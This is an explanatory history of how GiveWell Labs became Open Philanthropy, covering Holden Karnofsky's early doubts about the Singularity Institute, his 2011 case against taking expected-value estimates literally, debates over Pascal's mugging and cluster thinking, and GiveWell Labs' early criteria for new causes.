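# How GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy and came to prioritize risks from advanced AI

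## GiveWell before 2011 and its first contact with AI risk

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organization in San Francisco that grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Nearly all of its early money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy had directed over $4 billion in grants. Some of those grants fund work on AI risk, the danger that very capable artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe.

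GiveWell's leaders were slow to prioritize AI risk. In 2012, co-founder Holden Karnofsky publicly explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, then the main organization working on AI risk. He had known the Institute's main arguments since 2007 and agreed with a good part of them. In 2016, he announced that Open Philanthropy would give AI risk more senior staff time than any other area.

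Two of the organizations in this history changed their names. GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs in September 2011 as a part of GiveWell that could consider giving in any field. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, or Open Philanthropy for short, in August 2014 and a separate entity in June 2017. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it dropped the word "Project" in late 2019 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

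### How GiveWell chose charities

GiveWell began with eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate. In the autumn of 2006 they divided up topics such as malaria, microfinance and diarrheal disease, then called charities to ask what they did and what evidence they had that it worked. Most charities could not answer. An executive at one large organization accused Holden Karnofsky, one of the friends, of running a scam. Private foundations, which presumably knew more, refused to share what they had found. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former coworkers to work on the question full time, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. *Former Hedge-Fund Analysts Turn Attention to Charities* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007) reported that both were 26 and gave up six-figure incomes.

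They had set out their plan that April in GiveWell's *The Case for the Clear Fund*. Charities would apply for grants in seven causes, such as fighting epidemic disease in Africa or improving high schools in New York. In each cause, one grant would go to the charity with the most "proven, effective, scalable" approach, and GiveWell would publish everything behind the decision. The founders also named the measure they would use for each cause if they had perfect information. For epidemic disease, it was the number of people alive and functioning, per dollar per year, who would have been killed or debilitated by disease without the charity.

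Under that measure, a charity gets credit only for what would not have happened without it, so someone has to estimate what would have happened anyway. A donor also needs to know what the next dollar will do. Dividing the lives a charity saves by its budget may mislead, because a program that pays local doctors can't expand once there are no more local doctors to hire.

The founders also declined to rank causes against each other. They thought the choice between preventing a death and creating some number of jobs was a philosophical one for the donor, and GiveWell would compare charities only when their goals were similar.

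Publishing everything had a purpose beyond helping donors. In GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility* (2007), Karnofsky argued that transparency and measurement both follow from the thought that "we can always be wrong". Openness lets other people correct a mistake, and measurement lets the facts correct it. (That same month he and Hassenfeld promoted GiveWell on blogs and by email, in some cases deliberately hiding who they were. GiveWell later put this at length on its own public list of mistakes.)

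Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, recalled that few charities in the first round had in-house data that added much. The convincing studies were already public and concerned *programs*, such as handing out insecticide-treated bed nets. So in 2008 and 2009 GiveWell reviewed the research on aid programs, listed those with strong evidence, and looked for charities that carried them out. Through 2011 it stayed what Karnofsky called "passive", meaning that it looked for good existing organizations and supported them without conditions, and did not design its own projects.

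### Why research on a future technology did not fit

The 2007 plan left out organizations devoted to research, along with political advocacy and environmental protection, because such programs are the hardest to evaluate. An appendix sorted the whole charitable sector into categories and put research under "Help people tomorrow", with entries for incurable diseases, general health, and other issues such as public policy and road safety. Research on the dangers of advanced AI, which did not yet exist, would have fallen under other issues.

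The ideal measure is hard to apply to a group that studies how to make a future AI system safe. Most of the people it might save do not exist yet. The disaster would happen only once, so there is no comparison group, and nobody can observe in a given year whether the research has lowered the odds. A charity that hands out bed nets can cite trials that other people ran, but the Singularity Institute had no comparable evidence. In *Transparency and Accountability*, a discussion on the web forum Less Wrong from the period when VillageReach and Stop TB were GiveWell's top charities, one participant compared the problem to the Manhattan Project, which nobody could have scored in cities destroyed per year while it was still running. The reply was that charities able to count cases of tuberculosis prevented are, as a class, a better bet than charities that can count nothing.

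Medical research posed the same difficulty as AI. In December 2007 Greg Simon, president of the medical research group FasterCures, complained in a comment on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2007) that its approach had no proper place for medical research. GiveWell meant the exclusion to be temporary. The plan described it as appropriate for the first year, and the founders hoped eventually to cover the entire sector in some form. In January 2010 Beckstead (2010), in *Giving Now vs Giving Later*, asked GiveWell's mailing list whether donors should wait for better options. Karnofsky replied that much better options within international aid were unlikely to appear in the next few years, but that there was a good chance of finding one elsewhere, "particularly disease research".

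A rule about scope therefore cannot be the whole reason for GiveWell's distance from AI risk. Karnofsky also held a more general view about how useful things get done, which he described in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2007 he thought any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that good ideas came mostly from feedback loops, in which someone tries something, sees how it goes and adjusts it, many times over. He accepted that a few projects have an enormous effect, but he believed that they too came out of this process, and that estimating in advance how many lives a project would save was unlikely to help anyone pick them. He thought nonprofits had very poor feedback loops by default, and GiveWell was meant to remedy that.

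Someone who believes all this will be suspicious of a group whose output is arguments about events decades away, whatever those arguments are.

### The people Karnofsky met in 2007

The year GiveWell opened, Karnofsky met several people, mostly in New York, from the circle around the blog Overcoming Bias and later Less Wrong. He names Michael Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute by 2010, and Carl Shulman. The blogs dealt mainly with rationality, meaning how to form accurate beliefs and act on them. Many in this circle later became part of *effective altruism*, a community that tries to work out, using evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good, and to act on the answer. The term became prominent only in 2013, so Karnofsky calls his early contacts "pre-effective-altruists".

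Some evidence of the contact survives in comments that Shulman and Vassar left under Karnofsky's December 2007 post on humility. A charity's research director had suggested that GiveWell make more site visits. Shulman objected on what were really GiveWell's own principles. He argued that any charity can show off cute students for an afternoon, and that written statements, unlike conversations, can be posted on the website for every donor to read. A critic had also accused Karnofsky of lecturing people like children, and Vassar replied that most of the people one talks to essentially are little children.

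The argument they wanted Karnofsky to consider began with *expected value*. The expected value of an action is the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. A one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths therefore counts as one expected death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied this arithmetic to the far future in a short essay, "Astronomical Waste". If humanity survives, vastly more people may live in the future than are alive now, and a catastrophe that ends humanity would prevent all of those lives. Even a small reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe therefore has a higher expected value than anything a charity could do for people living today. Bostrom's conclusion for utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of well-being, was the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

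Bostrom defines an *existential risk* as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Karnofsky at first took the phrase to mean only extinction. The grantmakers later preferred a looser term, *global catastrophic risk*. GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* uses it for risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse. A pandemic that wrecked civilization for a century might count even if people eventually recovered. In a discussion with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Institute, transcribed in *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky said that global catastrophic risks were the right thing to be interested in and that arguing over which term to use would be "kind of a silly debate".

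Vassar, Shulman and their friends went on from existential risk in general to AI in particular, and to the views of Yudkowsky, the Institute's central thinker. He was concerned with the *value alignment problem*, which is how to make a powerful AI system pursue what people want. A system that is good at reaching goals does not necessarily have good ones. Yudkowsky called a system "friendly" if its objectives matched human values, and the worry was that nobody knew how to build one.

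Karnofsky recalls agreeing with a surprising amount of this. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle to him, he thought its arrival could be one of the most important developments in history, and he saw no particular reason to assume it would be friendly. He also liked the people who held these views, enjoyed Overcoming Bias, and found it natural to reason as explicitly as possible and put frankness ahead of politeness.

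What held him back was mostly a judgment about the people and about who agreed with them. Karnofsky had a degree in social studies and a few years in the hedge fund industry|

 behind him, and he felt unqualified to judge the technical case. So he looked for endorsements from people with relevant expertise and found few. He took the silence as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments, even if he did not know what they were. When he tried the arguments out on friends, the usual verdict was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He thought the Institute's staff had an unrealistic picture of their own abilities, since they seemed to consider it a live possibility that they would build artificial general intelligence (a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) themselves, well ahead of everyone else. He even distrusted his own liking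 for the circle. He suspected that he and they both gave too much weight to arguments in a certain kind of language, and he wanted to become more like people who had accomplished things.

Karnofsky wrote this account from memory in 2016, while explaining why he had changed his mind, and it contains at least one inconsistency, since he mentions attending the 2011 Singularity Summit but links to a post about the 2010 Summit. However, the concern about endorsements also appears in notes that GiveWell (2011) published of a conversation with the Institute. GiveWell's representatives observed that many impressive people had loose connections with the Institute but few explicitly endorsed its mission. The Institute's representatives replied by naming the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Neither was the kind of technical authority Karnofsky had in mind, but Tallinn had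 reportedly spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had not found one.

### The June 2010 post

Karnofsky gave his views in *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post published under GiveWell's name after readers kept asking about the Institute. He acknowledged that he had little to go on beyond reading the two blogs and speaking with Vassar. He believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. He intended to learn more, beginning with that year's Summit, a conference on the subject, and was open to changing his mind in either direction. In January 2012 he told a reader that he still endorsed all of these points.

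In a comment on the post, one reader wrote that friendly AI was a problem "not amenable to Givewell's standard methodology". Karnofsky agreed and added that the methodology was very much a work in progress.

Another reader, Paul Crowley, put the "Astronomical Waste" argument to Karnofsky, asking how, for anyone who values total well-being, the most efficient charity for people alive today could match one that achieved even a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky granted the point "if taken literally", though he said he was not a strict utilitarian. But he saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities. He had discussed many proposals for reducing such risks and was not convinced that any of them would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary good works, which also leave the world with more resources and more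 capable people. It bothered him that the arguments sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff.

This complaint is fair but narrower than it may seem. A donor can use Bostrom's arithmetic to estimate how much success would be worth, but not to judge whether a particular organization will succeed, or whether it might do harm, as a third commenter, Ian Turner, pointed out. Karnofsky said that a project which cut the odds of a major planet-wide catastrophe by 1 percent would deserve a lot of investment, so he was not denying the risk.

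Karnofsky's sharpest exchange was with Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University and later a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. Karnofsky had said that he did not want to fall for Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Beckstead replied that in some swing states a single vote has perhaps a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks that people who vote there have fallen for such an argument. By the same reasoning, it could be sensible to pay for a one-in-10-million chance of lowering existential risk by 1 percent, which is an expected reduction of one in a billion. With about 7 billion people alive, that would save about seven lives in expectation, before counting any future generations. Beckstead admitted that the comparison was imperfect because millions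 of other people vote, while few work on existential risk.

Karnofsky replied that he was willing to act on small probabilities if he had high confidence in them. He would pay, for example, to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. For the Institute he had no figure at all, only a story without serious empirical grounding. Beckstead objected that a person may be unable to say how likely the copper market is to do very well in thirty years and still be sure that the odds are better than one in a thousand, and that the same might be true of existential risks. This seems right about the risks themselves, but it helps less in judging a particular charity, whose effect on the risk could be zero or harmful. Karnofsky said he could not place the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low. He added that someone who felt confident it was above 0.01 percent would reach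 a different conclusion.

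## The 2011 argument against explicit expected-value estimates

In his 2010 exchange with Beckstead, Karnofsky said that he distrusted the case for the Singularity Institute, but he had no general account of how much a shaky estimate should count. He offered one in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (August 2011). The post is about charity in general and mentions human extinction only as an example. It opposes a method he called *explicit expected value*, in which donors write down a formula for the good that a dollar does, fill it in with best guesses, and give wherever the answer is highest. Karnofsky agreed that donors should try to do as much good as they can in expectation, but he thought a very rough estimate was a bad guide to this, even if it was as likely to be too low as too high.

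### The informal objections

One of Karnofsky's examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that recommends charities. In 2010 Crouch had argued for Deworm the World, which spent about 74 percent of its money on deworming programs in Kenya and India. Even if the charity wasted the rest, Crouch reasoned, the cost of saving a year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to about $4.60. That still compared well with treating tuberculosis, so he concluded that donors did not need to find out what the other 26 percent achieved. Karnofsky also cited people who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

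He had disliked this kind of reasoning for years before he could explain why formally, and he wrote that he trusted his informal objections more than the model. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that the same $1,000 would save two lives if it went to medical research. Explicit expected value favors the research. It also gives people little reason to check their beliefs. If trying to control the weather had the highest estimated value, it would be hard to justify an expensive study of whether anyone can do it. Charities would do best to announce that they run a promising type of program and then publish nothing about its progress.

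Karnofsky's clearest example was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, even though its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same formula would lower the new restaurant's rating from 5 to about 3.97, and the older one's only from 4.75 to about 4.70.

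### The formula

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky needed another measure of how far an estimate should move someone. He asked Dario Amodei, later an advisor to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics. The approach is *Bayesian*, meaning that it combines what one believed beforehand (the *prior*) with new evidence (here, the estimate). Amodei assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. The result is:

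adjusted mean = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

In other words, one averages the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Say the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 stands for an average use of the money. Someone then produces an estimate of 10:

- If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the adjusted value is about 9.9, so one can take the estimate almost literally.
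- If the error is 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight, and the adjusted value is 5.
- If the error is 10, the estimate gets only a hundredth of the prior's weight, and the adjusted value is about 0.1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the middle case in the first comment on GiveWell's copy of the post on Less Wrong. The two bell curves barely overlap, so if both were right, an estimate that high would occur about once in a trillion tries. Someone who saw it should suspect that the prior or the assumed error was wrong rather than settle on 5, because the formula is only reliable if both inputs are. Another commenter defended the charts as artificial examples that make the effect easy to see. That seems fair, but the same problem comes up again below, with more serious consequences.

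Karnofsky did not want donors to apply the formula to real charities because he thought it was usually impossible to write down a reasonable prior. Nobody knows, for example, whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others argue with it. David Barry, a reader, showed how much the choice of prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5 percent of charities. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260.

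In November 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* used the same model to explain why GiveWell looked at charities from many angles. Combining independent estimates reduces the error. One estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives an adjusted value of 0.1. Ten such estimates that agree give about 0.9, and a hundred give 5. When information is poor, another independent check is therefore worth more than a higher estimate. Karnofsky warned that cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent of each other, because they tend to share data and assumptions.

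This part of the argument holds up well, and it applies to much more than extinction. Anyone who compares many noisy estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high, a problem called the *optimizer's curse*. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's post as one proposed solution, though the post never uses the term.

### Pascal's mugging

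Blaise Pascal argued that people should act as if God exists, because they would risk only a finite loss for a possible infinite reward. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Yudkowsky (2007) and Bostrom (2009) with a version of this argument without infinities. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you assign to the threat, the stranger can name enough victims that paying has the higher expected value.

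Karnofsky pointed out that applying a big discount doesn't solve the problem. If someone multiplies the claim's value by 0.0001 because there is a 99.99 percent chance that it is worthless, the mugger can always offset the discount by adding more victims. Karnofsky instead let the uncertainty grow with the claim. Suppose someone estimates an action's value at X, but so roughly that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X. The error then has a standard deviation of X, and with the same prior as before, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1).

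| Claimed value X | After a flat 99.99% discount | After Bayesian adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The flat discount reduces modest claims more than the adjustment does, but it reduces huge claims far too little. Under the adjustment, a claim of 1 counts for more than any larger claim, and the adjusted value falls toward zero as claims grow. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, since a threat to harm one person should worry you more than an equally baseless threat to harm a hundred.

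The value falls like this only if the error grows about as fast as the claim. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, doubted that it grows so quickly. Karnofsky replied that for a back-of-the-envelope estimate, the chance that the right answer is zero or less stays constant (16 percent in his model), which requires the error to grow in proportion to the claim. He also tried an error half as large, and the value still peaked and then fell.

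### What a heavy-tailed prior does

The shape of the prior is a bigger problem. A normal distribution has very thin tails, so a value 10 standard deviations above the mean is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than the mean. A *heavy-tailed* distribution assigns much more probability to extreme values.

To see the difference, suppose a project is worth either X or nothing. In Karnofsky's model, an estimate of X with an error of X is about 1.65 times as likely if the project is worth X as if it is worth nothing, so it is weak evidence. The table gives the project's expected value after this estimate for three priors.

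| Claimed value X | Prior chance of 1/X² | Prior chance of 1/X | Prior chance of 1/√X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0165 | 1.64 | 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.000165 | 1.65 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000165 | 1.65 | 1,650 |

The table assumes equally weak evidence throughout. If the prior chance falls as 1/X², bigger claims count for less, as Karnofsky wanted. If it falls as 1/X, claims of all sizes count about the same. If it falls more slowly, the mugger wins by naming a bigger number. Karnofsky put the dividing line in the same place. He thought his conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior in which the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and that other priors have strange implications of their own.

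Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky had known since 2007, argued in the comments on GiveWell's November post that history rules out a normal prior for charities. Vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, only one charity in hundreds of billions would be 7 standard deviations above the median. Someone who held that prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than a typical charity.

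Shulman also derived what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time, then some projects, such as tracking asteroids, have enormous expected value. A normal prior virtually rules out projects with enormous value, so it implies that humanity is doomed, a conclusion that armchair reasoning about charities shouldn't be able to establish.

Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and said he had used it for simplicity. He found it defensible to use a *log-normal* prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Ord thought that even this left too little room for successes like smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution. If a log-normal prior and the error are each about one order of magnitude wide, the formula halves the number of zeros, so a claim of 1,000,000 shrinks to about 1,000 and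 a claim of 10,000 shrinks to about 100. The larger claim still has the higher estimate, and it can end up with the lower one only if the error, measured in orders of magnitude, grows with the claim.

Years later, a commenter on *How much do you believe your results* argued that the results of such models depend on the true differences between projects being about as large as the errors in measuring them. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the commenter said, this will almost never be true.

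### The replies and Karnofsky's answer

Shulman also objected on Less Wrong that choosing a thin-tailed prior amounts to assuming the mugging problem away. A popular proposal on the site was to give hypotheses higher prior probabilities the more briefly they can be described. Under such a rule, probabilities fall much more slowly than payoffs can rise. It takes only a few symbols to write 2^(10^1000), so a world in which an action makes that many puppies happy is not much harder to describe than one in which it makes ten puppies happy. Karnofsky answered that he had not endorsed any particular distribution, and that many people did not share Shulman's views on the right one.

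Shulman himself noted, however, that complexity-based priors don't automatically favor the Institute. If a vast future is possible, anything that slightly improves humanity's chances of reaching it also becomes more valuable, including vaccinating children. Another participant made a similar point about the mugger, who claims both that huge payoffs are possible and that handing over the money is the best way to get them. The second claim is easy to doubt even though the first is hard to rule out.

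The most detailed reply appeared on Less Wrong in March 2013 and argued that Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity. It first warned against counting the prior twice, since a careful estimator may already have lowered the estimate. Its main argument rested on the size of an estimate from Anna Salamon's talk at a Singularity Summit, that AI risk research saves about eight lives per dollar in expectation, or roughly one life for ten cents. Good international aid saved a life for about $1,000. Even without counting future generations, AI risk research would lose this comparison only if the chance that Salamon's estimate was right were below about 1 in 10,000.

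The reply also argued that evidence routinely overcomes low priors. If you run into an acquaintance in a foreign country, the odds against meeting that person were perhaps billions to one, but you are soon almost certain who it is. This is true, but it seems to help the Institute's case less than it might, because a chain of guesses like Salamon's calculation is much weaker evidence than seeing a face. Treating the calculation as either right or worthless also ignores the possibility that the research does harm, which a commenter had raised with Karnofsky in 2010.

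Karnofsky responded that he agreed with the reply's headline and always had. He thought the adjustment ruled out only charities that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their impact. He repeated this in 2014, writing that he had "long considered global catastrophic risk reduction to be a promising philanthropic cause". This fits what he had written in 2010, and it means the 2011 post was not an argument against AI risk as a cause.

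He also thought his critics had mistaken what his prior was about. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, compared a donor to an amateur picking stocks. Out of 100 of the amateur's investments, several might gain enormously, but he would still expect each one to lose money on average. In the same way, the future could be extraordinarily good without any particular donation having an extraordinary expected value. For a donation to have such a value, the donor would have to be in a position to find something everyone else had missed.

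This is a better argument than the bell curve, but it depends on how hard other people have looked. A stock price reflects the work of thousands of professionals. In 2011 hardly anyone was looking for ways to make AI safer, so the lack of competition was some reason to think that good opportunities might be left. (Karnofsky himself described the mechanisms that make philanthropy efficient as weaker than he would like.)

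### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) restates Karnofsky's position without the bell curves. *Sequence thinking* means building one model of a decision, making a best guess at each step and accepting the conclusion that follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives, working out which choice each one supports, and limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain.

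His example compares Charity A, which vaccinates children, with Charity B, which does research that might help people colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each, then cuts Charity A's estimate by 50 percent twice. Charity B's estimate gets successive cuts of 95 percent for speculative calculations, 75 percent for doubts about the organization, 80 percent for the views of experts and 95 percent for the poor track record of such charities. These seemingly cautious adjustments divide B's estimate by 8,000 and A's by 4, so B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. A guess about the value of colonizing space can easily produce an estimate that large.

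A cluster thinker, given the same information, counts the calculation as one weak point in favor of Charity B. The quality of the organization, the views of experts and the track record are more reliable and all favor Charity A, so the cluster thinker chooses A, however large the estimate for B is. Karnofsky wrote that an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another should get no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

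He defended this way of deciding by arguing that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and that successful forecasters tend to combine several models. He also asked readers to imagine a drunk person who has just thought of an argument for jumping from a height. That person should have a firm rule against doing strange and drastic things because of a calculation, rather than try to estimate how much the alcohol has distorted the calculation.

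In the comments, Robert Wiblin objected that if a cluster thinker had already given Charity B full marks for potential impact, learning that the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone had thought wouldn't change the decision. He suspected that cluster thinking goes wrong less often, but that its failures are concentrated where the stakes are highest. Beckstead worried that many small considerations could outweigh a big one, so that several arguments about rudeness and company policy might count for more than the chance of an action causing a nuclear meltdown. Helen Toner asked how to tell cluster thinking apart from rationalization, in which someone who loses one argument just produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other.

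Beckstead also found a technical problem. Karnofsky's formal companion piece again weights each model by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one model puts the value of an action at 1,000, give or take 10, and another puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives about 1,089, even though the second model is just as precise in proportion to its answer and almost rules out anything near 1,000. The companion piece also works with medians, because heavy-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. Karnofsky believed his points applied to means too, but he had not built a model to show it. This is a serious gap, since expected value is a mean and the tails drive it up.

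Under the approach in the 2014 post, people could still change Karnofsky's mind by making an argument more *robust*, i.e. less likely to be overturned by new information. They could do this by checking its steps and finding unrelated reasons for the same conclusion. He wrote that this had already happened with some effective altruists' views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks. These views had first struck him as naive chains of logic, but he had since learned that they rested on more research than he had thought. He even believed that the world needed more sequence thinking because it is better at producing new ideas, so he wanted to use it for exploration while relying on cluster thinking to make decisions.

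### Who used the "any imaginable probability" argument?

In 2011 Karnofsky reported meeting "numerous people" who used this argument, but he didn't name them. The best evidence that people used it is Yudkowsky's comment on GiveWell's post. He wrote that he had told others at the Institute "over and over" to stop using arguments about small probabilities of large impacts, which suggests that some of them did use such arguments. Some supporters also wrote on Less Wrong that they thought the Institute had a small chance of success, and asked whether it was still rational to donate.

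Yudkowsky himself rejected the argument. He wrote that if you can't argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact, you shouldn't bother. He thought that multiplying a huge payoff by a tiny probability shut down debate by making the facts irrelevant. Karnofsky had made almost the same complaint in 2010. Yudkowsky considered AI very likely to have an extremely large impact and called it "a screaming emergency". Vassar told Karnofsky that he was attacking a straw man. By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking who these believers in Pascal's mugging were supposed to be. When Karnofsky showed the Institute a draft of his 2014 companion piece, it asked him to add that it considered the risk it was working on highly probable.

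So Karnofsky was answering a real argument, but one that the Institute's leaders had disowned, and refuting it did not address their actual case. Answering Yudkowsky requires saying how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can do something about it, and the 2011 formula doesn't help with either question.

### Later philosophy on tiny probabilities

Philosophers have since studied the mugging and have mostly shown that every way of avoiding it has drawbacks. The best-known paper, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, proves that any theory of uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid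 a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, when A is not better than C.

A series of trades shows why. It starts with a certain benefit, and each trade lowers the chance of winning by 1 percent of its current value and makes the prize vastly larger. Each trade looks like a good deal, but after 1,000 of them the chance of winning is about 1 in 23,000, and more trades can make it as small as you like. If you accept every trade and think that "better than" is transitive, you have to prefer a tiny chance of a gigantic prize to the sure thing. Stopping at any point means turning down a far larger prize because of a slightly greater risk.

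Other work looks for a principled limit on following expected value. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, replaces expected value with *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Anyone who cares about the total value in the world is already very uncertain about that total, and Tarsney shows that this background uncertainty makes many ordinary good bets dominant. Bets that depend on small enough probabilities of extreme payoffs don't become dominant, so the theory doesn't require taking them.

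Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep standard decision theory and propose a "many muggers" reply. It is modeled on an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods and some might punish you for worshipping the wrong one. The mugger draws attention to one tiny chance of a great reward, but there are others. Less Wrong readers had made a similar point when they questioned whether paying the mugger is the best route to a huge payoff.

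Critics have often described giving to reduce AI risk as Pascalian, and none of this settles whether it is. One Less Wrong commenter thought that any reasonable person who heard "8 lives saved per dollar donated" would class it with Pascal's mugging. The *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* describes a broader worry: some people reject prioritizing the distant future because they don't want tiny probabilities to determine what they do. Kosonen argues that the case for prioritizing the far future can hold even if one discounts small probabilities.

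Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that a particular donation prevents it. Karnofsky's 2016 case for AI risk started from a probability of at least 10 percent that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, which is far higher than the probabilities in Pascalian arguments. The chance that one grant prevents a catastrophe could still be very small, but Karnofsky had told Beckstead in 2010 that he would act on a small probability if he had good reason to trust it.

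## GiveWell Labs and the search for new causes, 2011 to 2014

The month after Karnofsky published his argument against explicit expected-value estimates, he opened GiveWell's research to every kind of giving. His *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011), posted on 8 September, describes two constraints that had narrowed GiveWell's options. GiveWell had picked its fields in advance and disqualified charities outside them. It also had to recommend charities without knowing how much donors would then give, so it could only recommend those that could use almost any amount well.

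GiveWell Labs would be free of both constraints. GiveWell would spend about 25 percent of its research time on Labs and the rest still on finding international aid charities. Donors had promised Labs at least $1 million before anyone had chosen a project.

In *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) gave two reasons for the change. He wanted to find better giving opportunities, including groups that could do excellent work if someone picked a specific project and paid for all of it. He also wanted to be useful to people who give more than $1 million a year. GiveWell influenced more $100 donors than $10,000 donors, but far fewer than a hundred times as many, so most of the money came from the larger donors. The very largest donors usually wanted to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had little to offer them.

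Karnofsky admitted that a funder open to every field would find it harder to apply its principles consistently and would know less about each one. But someone new to giving can't tell in advance which field is best, and the best field can change. He guessed that medical research for poor countries had been a great choice until the Gates Foundation funded the best projects.

In October, Karnofsky (2011), in *GiveWell Labs*, listed what he was looking for:

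- **Upside:** the project could go extremely well, for example by producing knowledge that many others can use.
- **Likelihood of success:** past evidence suggests that it will do a respectable amount of good per dollar.
- **Accountability:** a failure would be visible, and GiveWell could publish and learn from it.
- **People:** GiveWell is confident in those running it.
- **Room for more funding:** it would not happen without GiveWell's money.

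Karnofsky again declined to rank projects by an estimate of the good they would do. Instead, a good opportunity had to meet one of the first two criteria, one of the next two, and the last. Handing out bed nets had a high likelihood of success but little upside. A speculative project could qualify if it had enormous upside, impressive people and no other funder. In principle, research on AI risk could qualify this way, although Karnofsky had doubts about the people at the Singularity Institute.

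### Learning from other funders

Karnofsky began with the history of philanthropy and found little written about it. His best source was a casebook of 100 celebrated foundation projects since 1900, which he reviewed in *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (Karnofsky, 2012). The casebook included the research behind the Green Revolution and the development of the Pap smear. Of the 14 cases that impressed him most, 9 were from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 were more recent. One possible explanation was that governments had since filled many of the gaps. US government spending on health, for example, rose from 0.26 percent of GDP in 1902 to 7.06 percent in 2009.

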